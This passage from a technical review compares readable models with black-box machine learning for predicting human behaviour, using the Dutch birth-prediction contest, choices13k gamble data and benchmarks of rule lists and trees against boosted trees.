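|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Demographic regression | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Survey | Intentions regression | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Survey | Boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Registers | Demographic regression | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Registers | Boosted trees | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.27 |

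On both data sources, the winning model's F1 was three times that of the demographic regression, but on the survey the regression was a very weak baseline. Predicting the average birth rate from the training data for everyone would have given a log-loss of about 0.53, better than the regression's 0.58.

The regression on intentions was much harder to beat, and only 38% of the survey submissions beat it. The winner's F1 was 0.12 higher than the regression's 0.64. The 95% interval for the winner's F1 (0.68 to 0.83) excludes the regression's score, but that score is also uncertain because only about 88 people in the test set had a child. When Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning model on 25 other splits of the survey, its original score fell near the middle of the results, so that score wasn't simply due to a lucky test set.

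### Where the winner's lead came from

The winning team, Stork Oracle, used boosted trees from the start, and its successive submissions show what else contributed to the lead:

| Submission | Main change | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Boosted trees with 36 predictors | 0.68 |
| Round 2 | Extra training rows from an earlier period | 0.70 |
| Round 3 | Partners' intentions and number of children | 0.72 |
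| Round 5 | More details about partners, the youngest child's birth year, new tuning | 0.76 |

The extra rows came from moving the task back three years, so that answers up to 2017 predicted births from 2018 to 2020. The added rows tripled the training sample. Partners' answers helped because having a child usually depends on two people's plans.

The final lead over the intentions regression was 0.12, and 0.08 of it appeared after the team had already adopted boosted trees. The later steps added rows and information about partners, which a logistic regression could also have used. They included smaller changes to the predictors and settings too, and with 395 test cases each difference is uncertain. The remaining 0.04 isn't a like-for-like gap either, because the boosted trees used 36 predictors and the regression used one.

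No team submitted a logistic regression with the 86 variables that the winner eventually used. The study's supplement lists several with fewer predictors. One with age, intentions, education and income scored 0.62. Another model, which also appears to be a regression, scored 0.64 with intentions, age, partnership status and religious attendance. Its creator found that adding gender, education, employment, income and number of children didn't improve it. Two single decision trees scored 0.59 and 0.61.

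Three teams in the supplement happened to choose similar predictors, so their results are the closest it has to a like-for-like comparison. All three used age, gender, partnership status, education, income, number of children and intentions, plus one to three others. A random forest scored 0.72, a logistic regression 0.58 and boosted trees 0.45. One black box did much better than the regression and the other much worse, so how each team coded the answers and handled missing ones probably mattered at least as much as the type of model.

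Some teams compared models on identical predictors before submitting. One reports that a random forest improved on a logistic regression with the same few variables, and another that LightGBM was consistently better than logistic regression and other alternatives. Neither team gives the size of the difference. Internal tests can also greatly overstate performance. A third team's random forest had an F1 of about 0.93 on its own test data but 0.61 on the organisers' held-out data.

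The importance of the predictors is easier to establish. Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning model without any questions about intentions, and its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Without those questions, boosted trees using dozens of facts about a person's life, relationships and attitudes did about as well as a logistic regression using two questions about their plans. The F1 of another team's LightGBM model, which used all the available variables from 2017 to 2020, also fell, from 0.71 to 0.54.

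### The threshold behind an F1 score

F1 depends on the probability threshold above which a model is counted as predicting a birth. The benchmark regressions used 50%. Several teams tuned the threshold instead, and one set it at 28%. When an event is uncommon, even a model that ranks people well may give few of them a probability above 50%, so lowering the threshold can raise F1 without improving the probabilities themselves.

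Of two submissions that used only age, one with boosted trees scored 0.21 and one with logistic regression scored zero. Births are most common in the middle of the age range, and trees can single out those ages. A logistic regression with a straight-line effect of age can't, and its predicted probabilities probably never passed the 50% threshold. Adding age squared and lowering the threshold would have raised its score above zero.

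On the registers, the winning team tuned its threshold to maximise F1, which helps explain why its score was so much higher than the demographic regression's. The gap is less dramatic on log-loss, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Predicting the 15% average for everyone would score about 0.42. The regression reached 0.34 and the boosted trees 0.27, so a regression with a few familiar variables achieved more than half of the boosted trees' improvement over predicting the average.

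The boosted trees used about 100 variables, so the remaining difference in log-loss reflects both better information and a more flexible model. Only one team submitted a logistic regression for the registers, and it scored an F1 of 0.38, again using different predictors.

### Larger networks and larger datasets

Two teams used neural networks designed for sequences of events. One trained a transformer from scratch on about 19 million life histories, each written as a string of symbols for events such as a move, a new job or a divorce. The other generated short biographies in plain English from the registers and fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters, on them. Both models reached an F1 of 0.57, slightly below the 0.59 of boosted trees with default settings.

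The language model's score also depended heavily on boosted trees. Each biography included a sentence giving a boosted-tree model's prediction, and the team attributes most of the performance to that sentence. A version without it did worse in the team's own tests. These results compare black boxes with each other, and they give no reason to think that a more complex one would have increased the lead over a regression.

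One flaw in the register data could have inflated the scores. Statistics Netherlands infers which unmarried people live together partly from whether they later have a child together, so household type in 2020 could reflect births in early 2021. When Sivak and colleagues removed potentially affected people from the test set, the winner's F1 fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, but the F1 of a second version of the language model fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Some of that larger drop may have occurred because the people removed were easier to predict.

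The survey model's F1 of 0.76 and the register model's 0.59 aren't directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when an event is more common, and 22% of people in the survey data had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. The survey rate was higher because some people left the panel early. The organisers knew the outcome for those who had already reported a birth, but often didn't know it for the others. When Sivak and colleagues adjusted the survey's training and test data to a rate of 15%, the survey model's F1 fell to 0.63.

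They also tested both models on the same survey respondents, using the linked registers. The survey model had a mean squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.12 for the register model, even though the register model was trained on about four million people. For this outcome, asking people about their plans improved prediction more than having thousands of times as many training rows.

### How predictable are births?

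Chance limits how accurately births can be predicted, because a couple who want a child may conceive in the first month or the thirtieth. A child born within three years has to be conceived within roughly the first 27 months. If couples had a 20% chance of conceiving each month, 0.2% would not conceive in that time (0.8²⁷). If the chance were 5%, 25% would not (0.95²⁷), even if they were otherwise identical to the couples who did.

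Sivak and colleagues estimated the predictive ceiling with a simulation. They created simulated people by sampling at random from the age, partnership status and intentions of 1,231 women in the panel. Those who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive every month. Each had a randomly drawn level of fertility that declined with age, and each pregnancy had an age-dependent chance of ending in a birth. The only other births were a small number assigned at random to represent contraceptive failure.

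The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to the simulated births, using age, age squared, partnership status and intentions. Only these variables and chance affected the outcome, so the regression's score on held-out simulated people estimates the ceiling on predictive performance. On the survey data, the F1 was 0.94 if contraceptive failure caused 1% of births and 0.86 if it caused 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned. For the registers, it was 0.96 and 0.88. A random forest gave almost the same results, as expected when the regression already includes every relevant variable.

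The winning survey model scored 0.10 to 0.18 below this ceiling. Its precision was as high as in the simulation, and 91% of the people it predicted would have a child did have one. The gap came from its lower sensitivity. It identified 66% of the people who had a child, compared with a simulated ceiling of 83% to 98%.

The real ceiling is probably lower, because the simulation left out people changing their minds, separating or disagreeing with their partners, all of which make births harder to predict. But medical or genetic data might explain some of the differences in fertility that the simulation treats as chance.

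A new algorithm alone seems unlikely to close much of the remaining gap. On the registers, the five best models included boosted trees, a transformer and a language model, yet they all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. Averaging the models' predictions didn't improve the score on either source, and neither did adding variables from other teams to the winning model. Adding the register model's predicted probabilities to a survey model did help, raising its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68, partly because the registers contained additional variables and partly because the register model was trained on data from so many people.

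More training data alone brought diminishing returns. Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning register model on random samples of different sizes. Its F1 was 0.50 with a sample as small as the survey's and eventually reached 0.59, but it improved only marginally beyond about 100,000 people. For the survey, they used the registers to fill in missing outcomes, which increased the training sample from 987 to 1,688, but the gains became small after about 1,000. They tested the effect of sample size only for boosted trees, so it is unknown whether a regression with the same variables would have stopped improving sooner.

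## Does more data favour the black box? Evidence from choices between gambles

In experiments where people choose between gambles, more data favoured the black box. With 90 training problems, psychological models beat every standard machine learning algorithm, but with about 9,000, an unrestricted neural network beat every established theory. Researchers then used the network to find what the theories had missed, and built a partly readable model that predicts almost as well. When others tested such networks on choices made in a laboratory instead of online, the networks no longer beat the best psychological model.

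### The task

Participants see two gambles, each described by its payoffs and their probabilities, and pick one. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests for language models, reproduces this problem from choices13k, the largest dataset of this kind:

| Machine | Likely payoff | Unlikely payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | $26 (95%) | −$1 (5%) |
| B | $21 (95%) | $23 (5%) |

The data form a table, as in a survey, but the predictors are complete because these eight numbers are everything that distinguishes the options. Many people also answer the same problem, so a model usually predicts the share who choose A, and researchers score it by mean squared error. The errors below are multiplied by 100, so an error of 1.00 means the predicted share is typically off by 10 percentage points.

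More data can mean more people per problem or more problems. More people make the observed share choosing each gamble less noisy, while more problems show how that share changes with payoffs and probabilities. The number of problems grew about a hundredfold between the early competitions and choices13k.

### Expected utility and prospect theory

Both theories give each gamble a value *V* that anyone can calculate by hand. Expected utility theory adds up the utilities of the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities:

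V = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ).

If utility equals money, Machine A is worth 0.95 × 26 − 0.05 × 1 = $24.65 and Machine B is worth $21.10. A curved utility function can represent dislike of risk. If we use square roots, so that $26 counts as 5.10 and a loss of $1 as −1, A still has the higher expected utility, at 4.79 compared with 4.59 for B.

Prospect theory also lets people misjudge probabilities:

V = Σ π(pᵢ) u(xᵢ).

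Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, estimated a weighting function from the answers of Swiss students:

π(p) = 0.5p^0.525 / (0.5p^0.525 + (1 − p)^0.525).

This formula gives the weight of the higher payoff, and the lower payoff gets the rest. It turns a 95% chance into a weight of 0.70 and a 5% chance into 0.10. The utility curves were almost straight, so the payoffs can be used unchanged. Machine A is then worth 0.70 × 26 − 0.30 × 1 = 17.9, and Machine B is worth 0.10 × 23 + 0.90 × 21 = 21.2. B is worth more under prospect theory because the 5% risk of losing a dollar gets a weight of 0.30.

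The logit formula turns the difference in value into a predicted share of people who choose A. If each dollar of difference adds 0.5 to the log-odds, that share is 86% under expected value and 16% under prospect theory.

A third model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), assumes that people combine a gamble's expected value with a few imagined outcomes. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) uses a version that draws three outcomes with one of four tools and adds random noise. One tool draws outcomes according to their real probabilities, one treats all outcomes as equally likely, one uses only whether each payoff is a gain or a loss, and one always draws the worst outcome. In the example, the expected value favours A, but the last three tools favour B.

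BEAST is transparent in the same way as a mixed logit because its steps can be written down and read, though its predictions require a simulation. *How Many Mechanisms?* runs 1,500 artificial decision-makers through 25 choices for every problem.

### With 90 training problems, theory won

In the 2015 Choice Prediction Competition, the organisers released people's choices in 90 problems and asked entrants to predict choices in new ones. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, compare the results with those of later models:

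| Model | Error on new problems | Typical miss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 7.39 | 27 |
| Random forest | 6.13 | 25 |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 10 |
| Competition winner (a variant of BEAST) | 0.88 | 9 |
| Random forest with features from BEAST | 0.87 | 9 |
| Ensemble that also uses BEAST's predictions | 0.70 | 8 |
| Neural network pretrained on BEAST's predictions | 0.53 | 7 |

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, attribute the failure of ordinary machine learning to the small number of problems. Eleven numbers described each problem, and 90 examples are too few to learn from scratch how those numbers combine. But not every theory did well either, since Bourgin and colleagues report that no prospect theory model reached the top ten.

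The features taken from BEAST, such as how often one gamble pays more than the other, are all calculated from the payoffs and probabilities, so they add no new information about a problem. They capture knowledge about how people tend to look at it. With these features, the random forest's error fell from 6.13 to 0.87.

Bourgin and colleagues supplied the same knowledge through training. They generated about 100,000 artificial problems, trained a network to imitate BEAST's answers to them, and then continued training on the real choices. The finished network takes only the raw description of the gambles as input.

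The next competition, in 2018, had 210 training problems and 60 test problems. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) describe the 20 entries in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*. They convert each entry's error into an equivalent number of observations, the number of people whose choices one would have to average to predict the next person better than the model does.

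| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees with BEAST's features and predictions | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best model without machine learning (based on BEAST) | 2 | 22.7 |
| Only entry without any behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The difference between the top two could easily be due to chance, so at this scale the black box had no clear lead over a readable theory. Plonsky and colleagues note that the winner's predictions correlated at 0.96 with BEAST's, and suggest using BEAST's mechanisms to explain them. That would make BEAST a surrogate for the boosted trees, but an analyst who wanted a readable model could use BEAST on its own.

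Choosing a good theory mattered much more than adding machine learning to it. On problems with known probabilities, before participants had any feedback, BEAST had an error of 1.00 and the best version of prospect theory had an error of 1.98. Giving a random forest each theory's predictions and the description of the problem lowered these errors only to 0.92 and 1.90.

### With thousands of problems, the network caught up

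To see what more data would do, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k through an online labour platform. It has 13,006 problems, each answered by 16 people on average. They trained the same network on growing shares of the data, with and without pretraining on BEAST:

| Share of training data | Number of problems | Reduction in error from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 2.3 |
| 25% | 2,601 | 0.09 |
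| 50% | 5,202 | 0.03 |
| 75% | 7,804 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 10,405 | 0.002 |

With 104 problems, the network's error was 3.9 without BEAST and 1.6 with it. With all the training data, both versions had an error of about 0.95. The network could learn almost everything useful in BEAST from a few thousand problems.

The type of algorithm also mattered. With the full training data, the random forest had an error of 1.41, slightly worse than the 1.38 the pretrained network reached with 4% of the data. Linear regression had an error of 4.02. This is probably weak evidence about transparent models in general, because a linear regression on the raw numbers can't multiply each payoff by its probability, which even expected value requires. A formula that includes this multiplication is still easy to follow.

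Part of the network's remaining error must be noise. If 16 people each chose once and were equally likely to pick either gamble, the observed share would have a variance of 0.25/16, or 1.56 on this scale. Participants chose five times under each feedback condition, so the noise is smaller, but it would still be 0.31 if all 80 choices were independent. The best networks may therefore be fairly close to the lowest error any model could achieve.

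Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) compared the network with the theories more systematically in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They used 9,831 problems, about 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and repeated the procedure 50 times. They also replaced the theories' hand-chosen curves with curves learned by small neural networks. In their version of expected utility, a network learns *u* but the formula stays the same, so a reader can still plot the curve. Their version of prospect theory learns both *u* and π.

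The learned utility curve beat every traditional one with a quarter of the training data, and the learned form of prospect theory beat the traditional forms with a fifth. Cumulative prospect theory, the most popular modern variant, did better than the simpler original theory on small datasets but slightly worse on the full one. BEAST outperformed all the other models when there was little data, but the unrestricted network overtook it as the data grew.

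| Model | Problems where it predicts the majority choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.33% |
| Unrestricted neural network | 84.81% |

The network gets about 25 more problems in a thousand right than prospect theory. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory. The gap between logits and boosted trees on travel surveys also grew with sample size, although a model of Dutch births gained little from data on more than about 100,000 people. But stated preference surveys usually contain a handful of scenarios, which makes many of them closer in this respect to the 2015 competition than to choices13k.

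### Turning the network's advantage into a readable model

Peterson and colleagues traced the source of the advantage by removing restrictions one at a time. Allowing a network to assign any value to each gamble, but separately from the other gamble, improved predictions more than the step from expected utility to prospect theory had. Allowing it to process both gambles together improved them even more. They then tested a model that still multiplied utilities by weights but let the utility curve change with the payoffs of both gambles, and it recovered much of that improvement. Letting the curve change only with the payoffs of the same gamble helped very little. How people value a payoff therefore seems to depend on the payoffs in the other gamble.

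The theory did worst relative to the network when every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other, and when a likely loss competed with a very uncertain gamble.

They used these findings to build a mixture of theories. This model has two utility curves, one of which gives extra weight to losses, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small chances. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weights for blending each pair of curves. If the loss-averse curve gets a weight of 0.7, the model uses 70% of that curve and 30% of the other. When one gamble is better in every outcome, the model doesn't use the curves or networks, and predicts the same share of choices for the better gamble in every such problem.

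The mixture predicted the majority choice in 84.15% of problems, within one percentage point of the unrestricted network. It needed less training data than the network and had slightly lower squared error. When the researchers adapted it to individual participants, its error on new choices was 5.8, compared with 6.3 for prospect theory.

The mixture is only partly transparent. A reader can plot all four curves, but the networks that blend them are black boxes, like the network that produces the taste weights in TasteNet-MNL. The best predictors of which utility curve the mixture used were the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs. A short rule based on these might replace one of the networks, with some loss of accuracy.

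*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) reports formulas that are readable throughout. They come from symbolic regression, which searches for equations and balances their length against their fit. On a similar selection of choices13k problems, the search rediscovered both expected utility and prospect theory. Its version of prospect theory predicted the majority choice in 82.4% of problems, about the same as the version with learned curves. If the figures are comparable, a formula that fits on one line is about 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the unrestricted network. The best-performing formula was slightly longer and was based mainly on each gamble's advantage over the other, so it too depends on context.

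Researchers have used the same approach beyond choices between gambles. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes how Fudenberg and Liang studied games in which an algorithm predicted players' moves correctly and the leading theory didn't. Players in those games were avoiding risk, and adding risk aversion to the theory was enough to match the algorithm. The new model also predicted well on other games.

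Ho and Griffiths describe an example closer to a survey, the Moral Machine, which collected over ten million answers about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Agrawal and colleagues repeatedly compared a readable model of these answers with a black box, and added patterns the black box had captured to the readable model until the two predicted about equally well.

The network can also generate new tests of a theory. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) trains a small network on 8,831 choices13k problems and searches its predictions for sets of choices that no utility function could explain. According to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, this method found both well-known and undocumented violations of expected utility theory, and experiments confirmed that people make such choices.

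### Completeness: how much is left to explain?

A large error can mean that a theory is poor or that people are unpredictable. Fudenberg and colleagues separate the two with a measure called completeness, the scale used earlier for the German wellbeing regressions:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

They applied it to data from 179 Swiss students, who had stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 gambles. The naive rule predicts the gamble's expected value. They estimated the best achievable error with a lookup table that predicts each gamble's average answer in the training data. With almost 180 answers per gamble, no rule based on payoffs and probabilities alone could predict much better than this table.

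| Prediction rule | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38)/(103.81 − 65.58), or 95%. Nearly all of its remaining error comes from different people giving different answers about the same gamble. A black box with the same inputs could therefore improve on this four-parameter formula only slightly, and a larger improvement would need information about the person.

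Completeness varies widely between tasks. For first moves in simple games, a theory based on how many steps ahead people reason was 68% complete in one set of games and 97% complete in another, where one move was clearly better than the rest. The best model tested of how people imitate random coin flips was only 24% complete. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), a neural network predicted over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games better than the leading theories, so those theories miss predictable patterns.

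How much of the distance to the unrestricted network a model covers depends on the naive rule used as the starting point. On choices13k, a coin toss would predict half of the majority choices. Prospect theory with learned curves covers 93% of the distance from there to the network, (82.33 − 50)/(84.81 − 50). Expected utility covers 90%, compared with 11% in the Swiss data, largely because the naive rule in the Swiss data is expected value, which is much harder to beat than a coin toss.

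### Restrictiveness: could the theory have fitted anything?

A theory can also be nearly complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. Researchers check for this by measuring the theory's restrictiveness. They generate many random patterns of behaviour, fit the theory to each as closely as possible, and divide its average error by that of a simple baseline. A score of 0 means that the theory fits every pattern exactly, and a score of 1 means that it fits them no better than the baseline does.

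*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* reports a score of only 0.28 for a common version of prospect theory on gambles with two outcomes, meaning that its error on invented behaviour was about a quarter of the baseline's. Because the theory can fit even invented behaviour this closely, its 95% completeness on real behaviour is weaker evidence that it describes how people think. The theory rules out more behaviour when gambles have more outcomes, so a good fit to those gambles would be more convincing.

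A model can be transparent without being restrictive. The prospect theory formula can fit many patterns, but a person can still read all four of its parameters. Low restrictiveness is not a problem for an analyst who only wants accurate predictions from a readable rule, as long as the rule does well on held-out data.

### Did the network learn about people or about one experiment?

Peterson and colleagues repeated their main findings on 1,000 further problems with new participants. But Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, argue that networks trained on choices13k had partly learned the peculiarities of that dataset. They trained models on either the 2015 laboratory data or the online data and tested them on both, as well as on data from the 2018 competition:

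| Model | Training data | Error, 2015 laboratory | Error, 2018 laboratory | Error, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 0.98 | 0.76 | 2.53 |
| Pretrained network | Laboratory | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Pretrained network | Online | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Unrestricted network of Peterson and colleagues | Online | 2.01 | 2.24 | 1.33 |

Every model did best in the setting it was trained on. The unrestricted network was trained on far more choice problems than the laboratory models, but its error on the 2015 laboratory choices was twice that of BEAST. The two pretrained networks had the same design, so the difference between them comes from the data.

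Online participants were closer to an even split when one gamble was plainly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that more of them were guessing or choosing carelessly. If 20% of people guess, a gamble that 95% of attentive people would choose is chosen by only 86% overall (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 95%). When the researchers added this kind of guessing and random noise to the network trained on laboratory data, its error on the online choices fell from 2.77 to 1.53. Noise therefore accounts for more than half, but not all, of the discrepancy.

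The mixture of theories makes a fixed prediction for problems where one gamble is better in every outcome. That prediction may describe how often online workers pay attention rather than a strategy people use to choose. A flexible model fitted to survey data could likewise learn how respondents rush through the questionnaire.

Studies of other gambles also found that black boxes transfer poorly. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* describes work by Andrews and colleagues in which black boxes predicted better than economic models within a dataset but worse across datasets. The economic models predicted better when the new dataset contained different gambles and the models had to extrapolate.

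Combining theory with machine learning may predict choices better than either alone. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) test the 2018 winner, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. It predicted more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted behaviour in new experimental settings better than direct generalisation from behaviour in another setting. The theory therefore helped even with plenty of data. But BEAST-GB is a set of boosted trees, so it is a better black box, and its accuracy is not evidence that the theory alone is enough.

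### Language models trained on experiments

The largest training set so far covers many tasks besides gambling. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduces Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicts what a participant will do from a description of the experiment in ordinary language, so it doesn't need a table with fixed columns.

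Its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. An obvious objection is that nobody can extract a theory from a language model's weights, however well it predicts. The results of Thomas and colleagues suggest a second objection, that a model may predict well because it has learned the habits of participants in certain kinds of experiment. Testing it on more people from the same experiments wouldn't reveal this. Researchers would need to test it with new tasks, new settings and instructions that change what a sensible participant should do.

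Centaur's developers also show how such a model could help produce readable ones. They asked a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain people's choices in one experiment, and used its explanation as a starting point for a better account of the participants' behaviour.

One approach in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) gives the language model a smaller role. The model uses the description of two gambles to score them on features inspired by BEAST, and a regression makes the prediction. A reader can see how much each feature counts, but not how the language model produced the scores.

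Other researchers train language models to give the explanation themselves. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), the models reason in words about choices13k problems before predicting what people will choose. Their reasoning invoked prospect theory in 113 problems and expected utility theory in 19. These explanations are easy to read, but like a surrogate tree, they would count as a transparent model only if someone turned them into a rule that makes its own predictions.

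## Can a few rules predict as well, and why do so many models tie?

Across 24 general datasets, compact rule-based models came close to boosted trees, with an average AUC about 0.01 lower. Rules do worse when an outcome depends smoothly on many predictors, but randomness in people's behaviour hides much of that weakness. The same randomness helps explain why very different models often predict about equally well.

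### How an algorithm grows a tree

The usual algorithm is greedy, meaning it picks the best next question without looking ahead. Suppose 40 of 100 employees in a survey are looking for a new job. The algorithm measures how mixed this group is, for example with the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share who are looking, which gives 0.48. It then tries every predictor and every cut point. A cut on job satisfaction might produce two groups of 50, one with 30 job-seekers and the other with 10. Their impurities are 0.48 and 0.32, so the average falls to 0.40. The algorithm keeps the split with the lowest average and repeats the search inside each group until it reaches a size limit.

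Greedy search can miss a good tree. If an outcome depends only on whether two answers match, a split on either answer alone may leave the impurity unchanged, so the algorithm may not choose it, even though a tree that splits on both answers would predict perfectly.

Programs for optimal sparse trees, such as GOSDT, search for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

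The number λ is the penalty added to a tree's error for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf lowers the score only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. A tree with four leaves and an error of 25% then scores 0.29, while one with seven leaves and an error of 23% scores 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the smaller tree is preferred.

Nobody could check every possible tree, so the search uses bounds to skip most of them. If a leaf misclassifies 0.8% of the cases, splitting it can reduce the error by at most 0.008 but adds a penalty of at least 0.01, so the program never needs to split it. Respondents who gave identical answers but had different outcomes also set a minimum error for every tree. The program discards a partly built tree, and every tree that could grow from it, when its lowest possible score is worse than the score of the best complete tree so far. The final tree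 is provably optimal for the training data and the chosen λ, though another tree may do better on new respondents.

### A short rule list

Here is an invented rule list that predicts whether an employee will look for a new job within a year:

1. If job satisfaction is below 4 out of 10, the probability is 65%.
2. Otherwise, if the contract ends within a year, it is 55%.
3. Otherwise, if the person is under 35 and has held the job for less than two years, it is 30%.
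4. Otherwise, it is 8%.

A 50-year-old with a satisfaction score of 3 and a permanent contract has a probability of 65%. The order of the rules matters because the second rule covers only people who score at least 4, so it doesn't give the probability for everyone whose contract is about to end.

CORELS searches for rule lists in much the same way as GOSDT searches for trees. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, notes that CORELS can certify that its list is optimal, but that the analyst must first turn every predictor into yes/no columns.

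### Why smooth effects take so many rules

In the example, an older employee with a permanent contract has a predicted probability of 65% at a satisfaction score of 3 and 8% at a score of 4. The true probability probably changes more gradually, which rules can approximate only with many small steps.

Suppose an outcome rises in a straight line with one predictor, whose values are spread evenly over its range. A model with *k* equal steps leaves 1/k² of that effect's variance unexplained. Two steps capture 75% of it, four capture 94% and ten capture 99%. One smooth effect is therefore cheap. The trouble starts when several predictors each add their own effect, because a tree has to repeat the steps for one predictor inside every step for the others. This is the cost of capturing 94% of each effect with a regular grid:

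| Predictors with smooth effects | Steps in an additive model | Leaves in a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 64 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,024 |

Nobody could read the last tree, and with 1,000 respondents it would have about one person per leaf.

As with small interactions, the loss matters less when the outcome is hard to predict. Replacing smooth effects with four steps per predictor would lower an R-squared of 0.99 to 0.93, but it would lower an R-squared of 0.30, as in the German wellbeing data, only to 0.28.

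### Trees against other transparent models

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of transparent models so far in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*. They compared 16 methods on 216 real datasets, 137 with a numeric outcome and 79 with a yes/no outcome. They tuned each method separately on each dataset, within limits meant to keep the models readable. Ordinary trees could have at most six levels, and EBMs at most two interaction terms.

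On numeric outcomes, the EBM had the best average rank. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short equation, was in the second group with a neural additive model and a polynomial regression. Trees and linear regression were in the bottom group. When Billa and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks, the EBM's lead over symbolic regression was not statistically significant. A short equation can therefore compete with the EBM's many curves, though symbolic regression's relative performance was worse on larger datasets, probably because its selection rule still favoured very short equations.

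Trees did better than linear models when no single predictor was strongly correlated with the outcome. But they were among the methods whose performance fell most when the researchers trained on three quarters of the outcome's range and tested on the rest, because trees can't extrapolate.

On yes/no outcomes, the EBM still generally did better than the other methods, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did worst. Billa and colleagues found no stable order among the rest. Knowing a dataset's size, balance or number of predictors didn't help them predict which method would do best, so an analyst with a yes/no outcome has to try several.

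The optimal trees had far fewer nodes than the greedy ones, but took up to 100 times as long to train and predicted slightly less well. This seems to conflict with the claim by Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, that the classic greedy algorithm rarely finds one of the best trees. Both can be true, because the claim is about balancing error and size, while the ranking by Billa and colleagues is based only on predictive performance.

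The study did not include boosted trees or any other standard black-box model, so it can't show how much accuracy a short tree loses by comparison.

### Rules against boosted trees

Krishnamoorthy made that comparison. One of the rule-based methods was RuleFit, which takes rules from an ensemble of trees and gives each a weight in a linear model, with a penalty that removes most of them. Another was the paper's own method, which limits the total number of rules and other terms. These are the average AUCs on the 24 real datasets:

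| Model | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.909 |
| EBM | 0.908 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.908 |
| RuleFit and other compact models | 0.898 to 0.900 |

The compact models made a little over 10% more ranking mistakes than LightGBM. On a wider set that added 16 artificial datasets, Krishnamoorthy's method scored within 0.014 of the boosted trees with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer components.

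The new method also addresses a weakness of many rule learners, which first discard predictors that look useless on their own. It scores each pair of predictors by

information from both together − information from the first − information from the second.

When an outcome depends only on whether two independent, evenly split answers match, either answer alone gives zero bits of information about it, but the two together give one bit. The pair therefore scores 1, and the method keeps it. The method beat every rival on datasets built around such pairs, but did worse where three or more predictors acted jointly.

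On average, the EBM was closer to the boosted trees than the rules were. But an EBM uses every predictor, as Schneider and colleagues point out, because its algorithm visits each one in turn. A 40-item questionnaire therefore produces 40 curves. A tree with seven leaves has six splits, so it can use at most six items. A researcher who needs a short screening questionnaire might accept a loss of 0.01 in AUC to use so few items.

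Direct tests on behavioural surveys seem to be rare. The single trees in the Dutch birth-prediction contest scored well below the winning boosted trees, but the winner had many more predictors. The best like-for-like evidence may come from a dataset on Portuguese school pupils that combines school records with a questionnaire. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained transparent and black-box models on it to identify pupils at risk of failing. The two kinds had similar overall accuracy, but the black boxes had higher precision among the 25% of pupils with the highest predicted risk. That measure matters to a school with enough tutors for a quarter of its pupils.

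### Many good models for the same data

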